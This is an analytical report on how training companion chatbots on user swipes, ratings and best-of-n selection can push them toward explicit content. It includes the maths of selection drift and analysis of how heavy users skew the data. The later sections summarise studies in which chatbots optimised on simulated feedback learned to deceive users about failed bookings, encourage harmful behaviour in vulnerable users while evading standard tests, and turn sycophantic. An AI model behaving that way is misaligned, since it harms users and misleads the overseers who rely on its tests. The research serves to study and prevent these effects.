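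Chai also selected among whole models. Outside developers and Chai's own staff submitted them, about 5,000 users tried each one, and those users' preferences determined its Elo score, which ranked it against other models. Beauchamp said this had cut the time needed to judge a model from 30 days to about three hours, and that the company evaluated 20 to 50 models a day. Developers would submit a model, look at its score, change something and try again. Users' preferences can also affect a model's weights this way, even if nobody trains on rerolls, because a developer who finds that more sexual replies raise the score can write more training data like them.

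Beauchamp told Latent Space that listeners would be "shocked" by the correlation between what users like and content that isn't family friendly, and that he could make any model "20% funnier" by teaching it to swear. This is the closest Chai's public accounts come to describing a selection gradient for edgy content, but it's weak evidence. The 20% sounds like a figure of speech, and swearing isn't sex or violence. He also raised the issue as a reason to use a safety test and to doubt that a higher score always means a better model.

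When the interviewers asked whether Chai separated users who wanted roleplay, therapy or explicit content, Beauchamp defended optimising for everyone at once by saying that people's preferences are "pretty correlated". That may be true of humour but is less obvious for sexual content, where a reply that one user loves can make another leave. A single score for everyone would hide that disagreement.

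Training can also counteract users' choices. In another press release, Chai described safety as "a performance metric, not a filter" and said it builds guidelines and suicide prevention data into training. A large enough penalty for explicit replies in the reward could make the model milder even though users prefer explicit ones. Suicide prevention data alone would probably do little to reduce sexual content.

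*Building and Aligning a Dialogue LLM with User Data and RL*, an undated post by practitioners, describes a process similar to Chai's without naming a company. The process uses the reply that a user keeps after swiping both as an example to imitate and as the preferred reply in a preference pair. The post also describes reward models that predict how many more turns a user will take or whether they will return the next day. A company could combine these in a simple weighted sum, choosing the weights to maximise seven-day retention. The post recommends filtering user preferences heavily because they are noisy, and says that results for retention-based rewards may not be final. The company deploys a model, collects logs, retrains and deploys again, so a user's swipe would affect other people's chats only after the next update.

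### What Character.AI did with swipes and stars

Character.AI had several times as many users as Chai and offered both swipes and star ratings. Its public statements provide more evidence that it trained on stars than on swipes, but they don't establish that it used either in the same way as Chai. The company has told creators that star ratings influence replies, without explaining whether the ratings trained a reward model, changed the chatbot or affected only the character that received them.

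The most suggestive evidence is a November 2025 Blockchain News summary of a Character.AI post about Kaiju, the company's own family of models. The summary lists reinforcement learning "based on user feedback" as part of the safety and alignment work on each model before release. That feedback could be swipes, stars, reports of inappropriate replies or something else. Training on reports would probably make replies milder, while training on swipes could make them milder or more extreme.

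The May 2026 version of Character.AI's privacy policy let the company use people's data to train its models, according to *AI Model Training Use of Chat and Voice Data* by ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms. Martisiute, in *Character AI Privacy Settings Guide* (September 2026), reports that the company says it does train on some user data, after taking steps to remove personal information. Users in the UK and the European Economic Area could supposedly opt out, although Martisiute couldn't find the setting. However, training on the text of chats doesn't necessarily mean training on users' choices, because a model can learn from a conversation without any record of which replies the user swiped away.

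Character.AI used people's reactions to choose between models. *How Character.ai scales AI entertainment with AI experimentation* is a case study by Statsig, which supplied the company's testing software. In it, a Character.AI data scientist calls live experiments "the tiebreaker" for deciding which models would best serve users. After tests by staff and attempts to provoke bad behaviour, the text modelling team judged models by signals such as engagement and safety. Statsig reports over 500 experiments so far that year, but these included changes to the interface and subscriptions as well as new models.

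Choosing models this way can select for intensity without any training on swipes. If two candidate models pass the safety checks and users spend more time with the more romantic one, that model will do better in the experiment. The effect could be small, because the company can only choose among the few models it has built, and those may differ in many other ways.

Someone with the chat logs and training records could check whether the training data included swipes and, if so, whether they moved the model toward or away from sexual and extreme content. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In a December statement about the auction of its platform, the company said the buyer will receive users' chat data, except data from under-18s, if a court approves the sale.

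## When selection makes a model more explicit

Training on users' choices makes a model more explicit if explicit replies earn more reward than other replies to the same message. How quickly this happens depends on the size of that advantage, but it can depend even more on how the company turns rewards into training data. With the same slight preference among users, the share of explicit replies could rise from 10% to 16% over ten rounds of training with one method, or pass 80% after two rounds with another.

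### The covariance formula

Suppose a model gives reply y to a certain message with probability p(y). The reply has a reward r(y), such as a reward model's score, and an intensity s(y), such as a classifier's rating of how sexual it is. Training multiplies each reply's probability by exp(ηr(y)), then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

p_η(y) = p(y) exp(ηr(y)) / Z

Here Z is the sum of p(y) exp(ηr(y)) over all replies, and η (eta) is the strength of the training. At η = 0 the model is unchanged, and as η grows its probability concentrates on the replies with the highest reward. Real training often approximates this, because many methods maximise the average reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. As Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) note in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, the exact solution has the form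 above with η = 1/β.

A small increase in η changes each probability at the rate p_η(y)(r(y) − r̄), where r̄ is the model's current average reward. Replies with above-average reward gain probability and the others lose it. To get the change in average intensity, multiply each of these rates by s(y) and add them up:

dE[s]/dη = Σ s(y) p_η(y) (r(y) − r̄) = E[sr] − E[s]E[r] = Cov(s, r)

E means the average over the model's replies. This covariance is the selection gradient. Suppose s is 1 for explicit replies and 0 for others. If a share p of replies is explicit, and their average reward is d higher than that of other replies, the covariance is p(1 − p)d.

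All these averages run over replies to one message, because training changes what the model writes back and not what users send. Suppose half of all messages come from romance scenes, where 20% of replies are explicit and the average reward is 0.9. The other half come from detective stories, where no replies are explicit and the average reward is 0.5. Across the whole log, explicit replies go with high reward. But if explicit and mild replies earn the same within the romance scenes, the covariance is zero for every message, and the formula predicts no drift. An analyst who pooled the log would expect one. (Imitating only the highest-rated replies in the log is less clean, since the new training data would contain more romance, and some of that could leak into the detective stories.)

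### The parallel in evolutionary biology

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. *The Price equation program* (2018) gives its covariance form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)

Each individual has a trait value z, the population average of z is z̄, and w is the individual's relative fitness, its number of offspring divided by the average number. For a chatbot, the individuals are possible replies, the trait is the reply's intensity, and relative fitness is the factor by which training multiplies the reply's probability.

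Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the full equation for language models:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

T is the average trait level, and ω is a reply's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The last term covers changes in a reply's own trait level. For explicitness, this term is zero unless the company changes its classifier between rounds, because the same text in the same scene is equally explicit whichever version of the model wrote it.

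This equation is exact for any kind of training, but computing ω requires the new model, so the equation can only explain a change after training, as Soubki and colleagues acknowledge. The version with r can predict the change beforehand if the training behaves like exponential reweighting.

In both settings, a trait can spread without anyone selecting for it. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness and also got floppy ears and curled tails. Soubki and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a user's suggested answer, and rewarded it only for correct answers. When the suggestions were right 75% or 90% of the time, two out of three training runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, the model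 rarely followed wrong suggestions. The covariance calculation matched the measured changes to within 0.016 on a scale where 1 means always following. A company that rewarded only long conversations could make its model more explicit in the same way.

Selection has also been tested with real users, although for farewells instead of sex. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's general assistant partly on a reward model that predicted which replies would get a heart reaction. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% when the heart reward had a weight of 0.1, and to 2.8% at a weight of 0.3. Training thus increased a trait that correlated with the reward, while average length, which the researchers had made sure was nearly uncorrelated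 with it, changed by no more than 2%. The replies also became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, which is a mild form of emotional intensity.

### A small preference over many rounds

Suppose 10% of a model's replies are explicit. Users keep 95% of the explicit replies and 90% of the others, and the company trains the next model to imitate the replies they keep. Out of 1,000 replies, users keep 95 explicit ones and 810 others, so 95/905, or 10.5%, of the new model's replies are explicit.

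The Price equation gives the same answer. Training multiplies the probability of explicit replies by 0.95/0.905 = 1.050 and that of other replies by 0.90/0.905 = 0.994. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × (1.050 − 0.994) ≈ 0.005, or about half a percentage point.

Each further round multiplies the odds of an explicit reply by 0.95/0.90. The explicit share would be 16% after ten rounds and 20% after fifteen, the number of model versions that Nie and colleagues describe at Meta. It would pass half after 41 rounds. The share would grow faster as it approached 50%, where p(1 − p) is largest. These figures assume that users' tastes stay the same and that each new model reproduces the kept replies perfectly.

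### The same preference with best-of-4

Suppose the company trains a reward model on those same clicks, and the model learns only that users keep explicit replies slightly more often. It scores every explicit reply 0.95 and every other reply 0.90. If the app draws four candidates and shows the highest-scoring one, as Chai's did, the user sees an explicit reply whenever at least one candidate is explicit. If each candidate has a 10% chance of being explicit, that happens 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, of the time.

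If the company then trains the chatbot on the replies the app showed, the new chatbot writes explicit replies 34% of the time even without selection. With best-of-4 selection, the app shows explicit replies 1 − 0.66⁴ of the time, or 81%. Two rounds of best-of-4 selection, with training in between, have the same effect as choosing the best of 16 replies from the original model.

| Rounds of retraining | Imitating kept replies | Imitating best-of-4 choices |
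|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 10.5% | 34% |
| 2 | 11.0% | 81% |
| 3 | 11.6% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 16% | nearly 100% |

The users are the same in both columns, but the results differ because imitating kept replies uses the size of the preference, while an argmax uses only the order of the scores. The second column would be the same even if the scores were 0.9001 and 0.9000.

This extreme case assumes a reward model that scores only explicitness, so 34% is a ceiling for this kind of selection. A real reward model also scores things like coherence, humour and length, and these differences often decide which candidate wins. Suppose the rest of the score follows a bell curve across candidates and is unrelated to explicitness. If explicit replies get a bonus of one standard deviation, best-of-4 selects one 20% of the time. With a bonus of a tenth of a standard deviation, the figure is 11%.

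Argmax selection can enter the training data even when a company shows users only one reply at a time. For each message it sampled, Meta's process generated several candidates, found the one with the highest reward, and added it to the next training set if its score passed a threshold. The main reward came from paid annotators' preferences, so it could favor explicitness more or less than a reward based on users' clicks would.

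### Theory of repeated retraining

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied what happens when a company keeps retraining a model on outputs that users chose. In each round the model produces K candidates, and the user picks candidate y with probability

exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + … + exp(r(y_K))]

so better candidates usually win, but not always. The next model learns to imitate the winners. No output can become more than K times as likely in one round, so offering fewer candidates slows the process down. When K is very large, each round amounts to the exponential reweighting above with η = 1, and t rounds amount to η = t. In other words, many gentle rounds add up to one forceful one.

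The average of exp(r), where r is the reward, provably rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of exp(r). The model improves fastest when its outputs differ a lot in reward, and it eventually produces only outputs with the highest reward available at the start. A roleplay model could therefore end up entirely explicit or entirely mild, depending on which replies score highest.

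The same researchers tried this on an image generator trained on ten classes of small pictures. When they rewarded aeroplanes, the model produced almost nothing else after ten rounds of retraining. In another run, they rewarded a classifier's confidence in its label, whatever the label was. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the classes' shares of the output grew increasingly unequal. A companion app is closer to this second run, because it would probably reward engagement rather than explicitness itself.

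The proof assumes that every user has the same fixed tastes. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) instead consider two groups with different tastes, where the first makes a share q of the choices and the second makes the rest. If each group has little interest in the other's favourites, the model settles on a mixture in which the first group's favourites have a share close to q. If the group that wants explicit replies makes a minority of the choices, explicit replies would therefore be a minority of the output. This result depends on training on individual picks. If the company averages everyone's preferences into one score and always picks the highest-scoring reply, the model can still end up producing only one kind of reply.

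Users' tastes may also change in response to the model. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), users' preferences move toward the average of what the model produces. An output with an early advantage can then take over completely, because the model makes more of it and users come to like it more. The proof only covers cases where the model and the users already strongly favour that output, so it doesn't show that a small initial lean toward explicit replies would be enough. It also assumes that users come to like what they see more of, but some may get bored of explicit replies.

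Retraining a model on its own outputs does little without selection. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave language models traits such as superstitious optimism and "bliss", a mystical and emotionally effusive tone. They then trained each new model on its predecessor's writing. The traits mostly stayed level or faded. A trait grew in only 12 of the 270 trials where models learned from free-form documents. We should expect this from the covariance formula, since imitating all outputs equally makes every ω close to 1.

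The traits did grow reliably when Roe and colleagues used DPO, which trains on preference pairs. They marked the latest model's reply as preferred and the original model's as rejected, so training usually favoured replies with more of the trait. The experiment involved no users and no sexual traits, but it is the best evidence so far that a language model's emotional tone can keep escalating over several rounds if training consistently favours it.

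### What slows or stops the drift

A penalty for moving away from the starting model limits drift, but the limit can be very loose. With the earlier scores of 0.95 and 0.90, the exact solution multiplies the odds of an explicit reply by exp(0.05/β). At β = 1, the share of explicit replies rises from 10% to 10.5%. At β = 0.1 it rises to 15.5%, and at β = 0.01 to 94%.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers usually set the penalty weight β between 0.01 and 0.1. They also show that when the reward comes from comparisons between two replies, and a share p of people prefer a reply, the trained model gives that reply a probability proportional to its original probability times p^(1/β). When 80% of people prefer one of two equally likely replies and β is 0.1, the model produces it 99.9999% of the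 time. With the same β, a 55% majority for the explicit reply is enough to raise its share from 10% to 45%.

The penalty also weakens if the model it measures drift from changes. Ten rounds at β = 1, each measured from the previous round's model, allow as much drift as one round at β = 0.1. Meta measured from a moving average of its initial and intermediate models, so the reference follows the drift with a delay. When Roe and colleagues restarted each round from the original model instead of the latest one, most of the growth under DPO disappeared.

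Mixing in fresh human writing works well against weak selection but less well against strong selection. Suppose half of each training set is human-written text, of which 10% is explicit, and the other half comes from users' choices. In the mild example, the share of explicit replies never rises above about 10.5%. In the best-of-4 example, it levels off at 52%. With 80% human text it levels off at 20%, although an app that still used best-of-4 on that model would show explicit replies 58% of the time. Human text only helps if it is milder than the model, so adding a lot of erotic fan fiction would have the opposite effect.

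Theory gives a rough idea of how much reference data is enough to keep training stable. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends Ferbach and colleagues' model to users whose preferences differ and fluctuate. If more than 1 − 1/K of the training data comes from a fixed reference source, where K is the number of candidates users choose from, the generative model settles on one outcome wherever it starts, and small errors in the reward have only small effects. For four candidates, that means more than 75%. With no reference data, a slight change in the reward can lead to a completely different outcome. The 75% is sufficient but may not be necessary, since two-thirds real data kept the classes roughly even in Ferbach and colleagues' image experiment. Organised users are harder to counter. *Self-Consuming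 Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data didn't protect an image generator from people who chose outputs to misalign it.

Filtering explicit replies out of the training data stops those replies from spreading, but selection can still make the remaining replies more suggestive. Suppose 60% of a model's replies are mild, 30% are suggestive and 10% are explicit, and users keep 60% of the mild replies, 72% of the suggestive ones and 86% of the explicit ones. After ten rounds of training the model to imitate the kept replies, 60% of its replies would be explicit. If a perfect filter removed all explicit replies before each round of training, none would be explicit after ten rounds, but 76% would be suggestive, up from 30%.

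A company can instead subtract a penalty λs from the reward, as Soubki and colleagues suggest. The gradient becomes Cov(s, r) − λVar(s), which equals p(1 − p)(d − λ) when replies are either explicit or not. Setting λ equal to d cancels the drift. With an argmax, the penalty again has either no effect or its full effect. In the best-of-4 example, a penalty of 0.04 changes nothing, while a penalty of 0.06 ranks every explicit reply below all the others. The app then shows an explicit reply only if all four candidates are explicit, which happens once in 10,000 messages.

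The company needs to know the gradient to choose λ. Nie and colleagues compared chosen and rejected replies for features such as length, formatting and emoji use, so that training wouldn't accidentally amplify them. The same comparison with a classifier for sexual content would measure this gradient directly. Nie and colleagues' twelfth model beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time by reward model score on user traffic, but people didn't chat more with it, and one engagement measure fell by 2.9%. They have since tried to keep this win rate below 65%, so that each round changes the model less. Beirami and colleagues proved that best-of-2 selection can win at most 67% of the time against the original model, so Meta's limit allows roughly as much selection per round as best-of-2.

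Drift also slows when explicit replies are very rare or very common, because p(1 − p) is then small. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that if the starting model gives a reply zero probability, no reward can raise that probability. When explicit replies are very common, quality may suffer. The DPO models that grew more blissful began to write in short, repetitive sentences. Users would probably start to reroll such replies, which would lower their reward.

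### What each explanation predicts

If a minority of users drives the drift, giving every user equal weight should remove most of it. A company's gradient is the average of its users' gradients, weighted by how much training data each supplies. Suppose 5% of users make 40% of the choices and keep explicit replies 40 percentage points more often than mild ones, while everyone else keeps them 5 points less often. Weighting by choices gives explicit replies an advantage of 0.4 × 40 − 0.6 × 5, or 13 points. If each user counts equally, the advantage becomes 0.05 × 40 − 0.95 × 5, or about −3 points, and the model grows milder.

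If everyone else is indifferent instead, equal weighting cuts the advantage from 16 points to 2 but doesn't eliminate it. An argmax could still amplify those 2 points, so a researcher should compare the gradients before and after reweighting as well as counting the explicit replies that best-of-4 selects.

If filters drive the drift, replies should cluster just below the level that the filter blocks, and the cluster should move when the company changes that level. But clustering alone is weak evidence, because any selection for intensity pushes replies up against a filter, as the suggestive replies in the example above show. Content that the filter ignores would be more informative. On an app that filters sex but not violence, the filter explanation predicts drift in sexual replies and none in violent ones. It also predicts that the drift will stop if the company removes the filter, while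 the other explanations predict that replies will continue past the old limit.

If the feedback label causes the drift toward explicit replies, changing the label should change the drift even when the users stay the same. A researcher could train two reward models on the same conversations, one to predict whether the chat continues and the other to predict star ratings, and then use each to select from the same candidate replies. If only the continuation model selects more explicit replies, the label is at least part of the cause. Training would have to give each user equal weight in both models. Otherwise, the continuation model might select explicit replies only because more of its training data came from the people who chat the most.

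## Can a minority of users drive the change?

A small group of users can make a model more explicit if it supplies enough of the feedback and has strong enough preferences. Suppose 5% of an app's users supply 30% of its rated replies. They keep 95% of explicit replies but only 50% of other replies. Everyone else leans slightly the other way, keeping 85% of explicit replies and 92% of the rest. (These figures are illustrative too.)

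| | Explicit replies kept | Other replies kept |
|---|---|---|
| The 5% | 95% | 50% |
| Everyone else | 85% | 92% |
| All users, counted by reply | 88% | 79% |
| All users, counted by user | 86% | 90% |

Explicit replies score 88% against 79% for other replies when the company counts every rated reply equally, but 86% against 90% when it counts every user equally. A reward model trained on the pooled replies would learn a preference for explicit replies that 95% of users don't have.

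The minority wins the first count because its preferences are much stronger. It keeps explicit replies 45 percentage points more often than other replies, while the majority keeps them 7 points less often. If the minority supplies a share q of the rated replies, explicit replies win this count whenever 45q is greater than 7(1 − q), so the minority needs only about 13.5% of the ratings. If the minority is 5% of users, it reaches that share by rating about three times as many replies per person as everyone else, and in the example it rates about eight times as many. The majority also has to be fairly tolerant of explicit replies. If it kept only 70% of them, explicit replies would lose both counts.

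This assumes that both groups see the same mix of explicit and other replies. In practice, people who want explicit scenes write them and so see more explicit replies. If 90% of the minority's replies were explicit and only 1% of everyone else's were, explicit replies would win 93% to 92% even with every user counted equally. This is because most ratings of explicit replies would come from people who like them. Comparing replies to the same message avoids this problem.

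### Where the extra weight comes from

The simplest way for a minority of users to gain extra weight is through long chats. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analysed chats that users had donated to researchers. The 98 Character.AI chats averaged 64 turns, but half had 32 or fewer. The Replika chats averaged 564 turns, mostly because a few were extremely long. The donors chose what to share, and the researchers left out roleplay unrelated to the user's real identity, so chat lengths in fictional roleplay may be more or less uneven. But if a company takes one training example from each turn, as Chai seems to have done, a few long chats can supply more examples than many short ones.

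Rerolls add to the imbalance. In the earlier example, a company that made a preference pair from every rejected reply would get 81 pairs from the user who wanted explicit replies for each pair from the user who didn't.

Ratings are voluntary, so they overrepresent people who like to rate. Suppose everyone chats equally, but a 5% minority answers half of the rating requests it receives and everyone else answers a tenth of theirs. The minority then supplies 21% of the ratings. If its members also chat for twice as long as other users, they supply 34%.

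Users who dislike what they see may also leave and stop giving the company feedback. Suppose the majority loses a tenth of its remaining members each month, the minority loses nobody, and no new users join. After eleven months the minority makes up 14% of the users, and explicit replies win even if the company counts every user equally. New users would slow this down, unless the app's reputation put off people with milder tastes.

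When a user leaves, the replies just before the departure get negative continuation labels. But that user adds only a handful of negative labels, while someone who stays for 1,000 replies adds hundreds of positive ones. Reroll labels and star ratings can fail to record the departure at all.

Retention is a better check because it counts each person once. In Chai's 30-day test, all three reward models raised the share of new users who were still active at the end. This is some evidence against the idea that Chai's system pleased a few heavy users at the expense of everyone else, although people with milder tastes may have already avoided the app.

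### How concentrated use is in chat logs

Companion apps rarely publish their logs, so the best public evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations that users let researchers publish in return for free access to OpenAI's GPT models. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) used a language model to classify 573,453 English conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The model labelled 34% as fiction, which included roleplay, and 10% as sexually explicit. About nine in ten of the explicit conversations were fiction. The 10% figure is probably a little low, because the classifier found only 69% of the explicit conversations in a hand-labelled sample.

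The most active 2% of fiction users, roughly 200 people, produced over 80% of the fiction conversations. They averaged more than 750 conversations each, compared with about four for everyone else. When the researchers counted only one conversation per user, fiction fell from 34% of the dataset to 7.1%. A company that trained on the whole log would therefore train on nearly five times the share of fiction that its typical user wanted.

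Heavy users also did something similar to rerolling. The most prolific one started nearly the same story thousands of times over several months. This user would usually then revise the prompt to include part of the model's last reply, which suggests that they had finally got one they liked. On average, 42% of the prompts from users with at least two fiction conversations were near-duplicates, compared with 69% for the top 2% of those users and 85% for the ten most prolific. Some of this increase comes from how Gupta and colleagues calculated repetition, since a user with two identical prompts can score only 50%, while one with a thousand can score nearly 100%.

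The 80% figure covers all fiction, including time travel stories and fake news articles, so the heaviest users' share of explicit conversations could be higher or lower. The researchers released their labels, which anyone could use to count each user with explicit conversations only once.

Violence appears to be rarer than sex in these logs. In *WildChat* (2024), the paper that introduced the dataset, OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 5.93% of the material as sexual and 0.79% as violent. The two rates may not be directly comparable, because a classifier can have a higher threshold for violence than for sex.

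*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat greatly overrepresents heavy users. Activity also varied widely among Copilot users, but the heaviest users there were more likely to be working on professional tasks, so heavy use doesn't imply a taste for explicit content. Heavy users already differed from other users in their early conversations, and individual habits changed little over time. If roleplay users are similar, a minority with extreme tastes probably brings those tastes to the app instead of developing them there.

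More recent data cover more roleplay but count text instead of people. OpenRouter passes developers' requests on to many different models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2026) classified samples of its traffic and found that roleplay made up about 52% of the text going through open-weight models. Nearly 60% of the roleplay text was classified as games and roleplaying games, and 15.4% as adult content. The true share of sexual roleplay could be higher, since an explicit scene in a fantasy quest might count as a game. A few popular apps or very active users could also account for much of the total.

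The available evidence shows that a small group of users can produce most of the fiction in a chat log, but it is less clear that this group wants more explicit or violent replies than everyone else. Only an app's own logs could show whether an equally small group submits most of its ratings. Posts about compulsive chatbot use also don't suggest that heavy users all want the same thing. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, posts about sexual content weren't strongly correlated with any of the three types of addiction.

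### An experiment in which 2% of users were enough

The closest experiment trained models on simulated users' feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. They put it in four situations:

- A user discussed a problem such as drinking, gambling or theft with a chatbot therapist.
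- A user asked for a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool always failed.
- A user asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time.
- A user asked a politically loaded question.

Another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs down. They then trained the chatbot with KTO, a method similar to DPO that learns from single replies marked good or bad instead of pairs. They repeated this process with the new chatbot until ratings stopped rising.

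At first, all the simulated users were what the researchers call "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. Within a few rounds the chatbot was encouraging drug use and theft. It also told users that failed bookings had gone through.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users gameable. Their profiles described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the gameable users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when only 2% of users were gameable, and it harmed those users about as often as when they were a larger share.

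The way the researchers chose training examples may have given the minority more influence. If they ranked all the conversations together, the 2% could have supplied up to 32% of the thumbs-up examples, since only one in sixteen conversations got that label. Real apps may have a similar bias if people mainly rate the replies they love or hate.

In a forum post with the same title, the researchers argue that the number of gameable users matters more than their share. A model can learn about Paris even if far less than 5% of its training text is about the city. If this is right, a large app's model could learn to serve a tiny minority of users that a small app would have too little data to detect.

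The chatbot learned to target gameable users even when their profiles didn't describe them as gullible. In one variation, the two groups' profiles differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target those described as gullible. Williams and colleagues also found similar harmful behaviour when they trained three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 on gameable users.

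#### Safety data and filters

The researchers first tried adding publicly available safety examples to each round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they didn't reduce harmful behaviour much. But they improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so a company that relied on those tests might have concluded that the problem was solved.

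The second approach used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The researchers tried giving it a simple instruction, a list of principles and a five-point harm scale. They also tried using the removed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every task. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot began talking users out of booking instead.

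In the therapy task, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, yet the chatbot still became harmful. The researchers think that slightly worse advice got slightly better ratings in the conversations that passed the filter, and that the chatbot learned from this to give even worse advice. By the end, the filter was rejecting nearly every therapy conversation.

This matters for roleplay because filtering explicit replies out of the training data might not stop a model from writing them. In the earlier calculation, a perfect filter kept explicit replies at zero because each new model imitated only the replies that passed. But a model trained to prefer suggestive replies over mild ones could write explicit replies even if its training data contained none.

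#### How far the result applies

The users were simulated and the tasks didn't involve sexual roleplay. The researchers ran the 2% test only on the therapy task, where the profiles made the two groups easy to tell apart. They say they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how common it is. They considered an experiment with real users too costly and possibly unethical.

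There doesn't seem to be an exact replication, but some later studies are similar. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, also trained a chatbot therapist on simulated users' ratings, but then tested it for deception in general situations. It deceived in 27.9% of the tests when none of the users were biased toward harmful advice, 30.5% when 10% were, 28.8% when 20% were, and 36.5% when all were. The dip at 20% suggests that a difference of two or three points could be chance.

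*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) found that training models to win over simulated audiences improved their performance but also increased deception and harmful rhetoric. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user's votes could change a model's behaviour for everyone, although it studied deliberate attacks. Neither study tested sexual content or used feedback from an app's real users.

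### Targeted replies and a general shift

Feedback from a minority of users might lead the model to write intense replies only for people who seem to want them, or it might make the model more intense with everyone. Most users wouldn't notice the first effect, and adults who asked for explicit fiction might be happy with it. The second could give users sexual content they didn't ask for.

Williams and colleagues mostly found that the chatbot's behaviour changed only with gameable users. When 2% of therapy users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A reader of the forum post asked whether tests that included signs of a gameable user would reveal the harm, and the researchers expected them to catch some of the behaviour but not all of it. Testing a roleplay app only with neutral opening messages could therefore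 miss a large change in romantic scenes. Hu and colleagues found some spread to other settings, since their chatbot became somewhat more deceptive outside therapy.

A roleplay model usually has plenty of clues about what a user wants, including the character definition and the user's own messages. But clues can mislead, and the first example shows why a model might guess too boldly. Suppose the model must choose between an explicit reply and a mild one without knowing which group the user belongs to. A minority user is 45 percentage points more likely to keep the explicit reply than the mild one, while any other user is 7 points less likely to. On average, the explicit reply is therefore kept more often whenever the model estimates a chance above 13.5% that the user wants it, so even a user with a one in seven chance of wanting an explicit reply would get one.

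Williams and colleagues observed similar mistakes when they gave both groups identical opening messages, so the chatbot had to identify gameable users from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with everyone else. Half of the users in that test were gameable. If the same rates applied to an app where 5% of users wanted intense replies, 84% of the conversations with intense replies would be with people who didn't want them. The real figure would probably be lower, because the researchers expect a model to risk harmful replies less often when gameable users are rarer.

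Pooled user ratings have helped change a model's behaviour toward everyone in at least one case. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's statements quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened its main reward signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI didn't say that a minority of raters was responsible.

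### The case for broad demand

On some apps, most users may want at least some intensity. Only 5% of the popular Character.AI characters that Kieserman and colleagues examined had a relationship with the user that was clearly not intimate, such as a family relationship. The others were intimate or left the possibility open. However, if popularity is measured by the number of chats rather than the number of people, heavy users also have extra influence over which characters count as popular.

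*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) analysed over 40 million images from CivitAI, where people share image generators and the pictures they make. The share that the site classified as not safe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. This suggests more than a niche interest, but the figure counts images rather than users, and a few people can post thousands each. An earlier study cited in the paper found that not-safe-for-work images also got more engagement, which would give people who want attention a reason to post them.

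Reddit posts suggest the opposite. *Me and My Bot* (2026) found that sexual roleplay was the main topic of less than 8% of posts about relationships with AI companions, while companionship and romance were each about six times as common. The study gave each post only one topic, so a post about companionship that also mentioned sex counted as companionship. People may also prefer not to discuss their sexual chats with strangers. The *WildChat* paper suggests how large this effect could be. The same moderation classifier flagged 5.93% of WildChat as sexual but only 0.08% of ShareGPT, a collection of chats that people had chosen to share one at a time.

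A slight preference that nearly everyone shares can also drive the change, because repeated training can amplify it. Whether a minority is responsible probably varies between apps, because people who want explicit roleplay choose apps that allow it. If 60% of users in the first example had the minority's tastes, explicit replies would win 91% to 67% with every user counted equally.

### Caps and equal weighting

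A company can reduce heavy users' influence by giving each user the same total weight. If someone supplies n labels, each label gets a weight of 1/n. In the first example, this is enough to make explicit replies lose.

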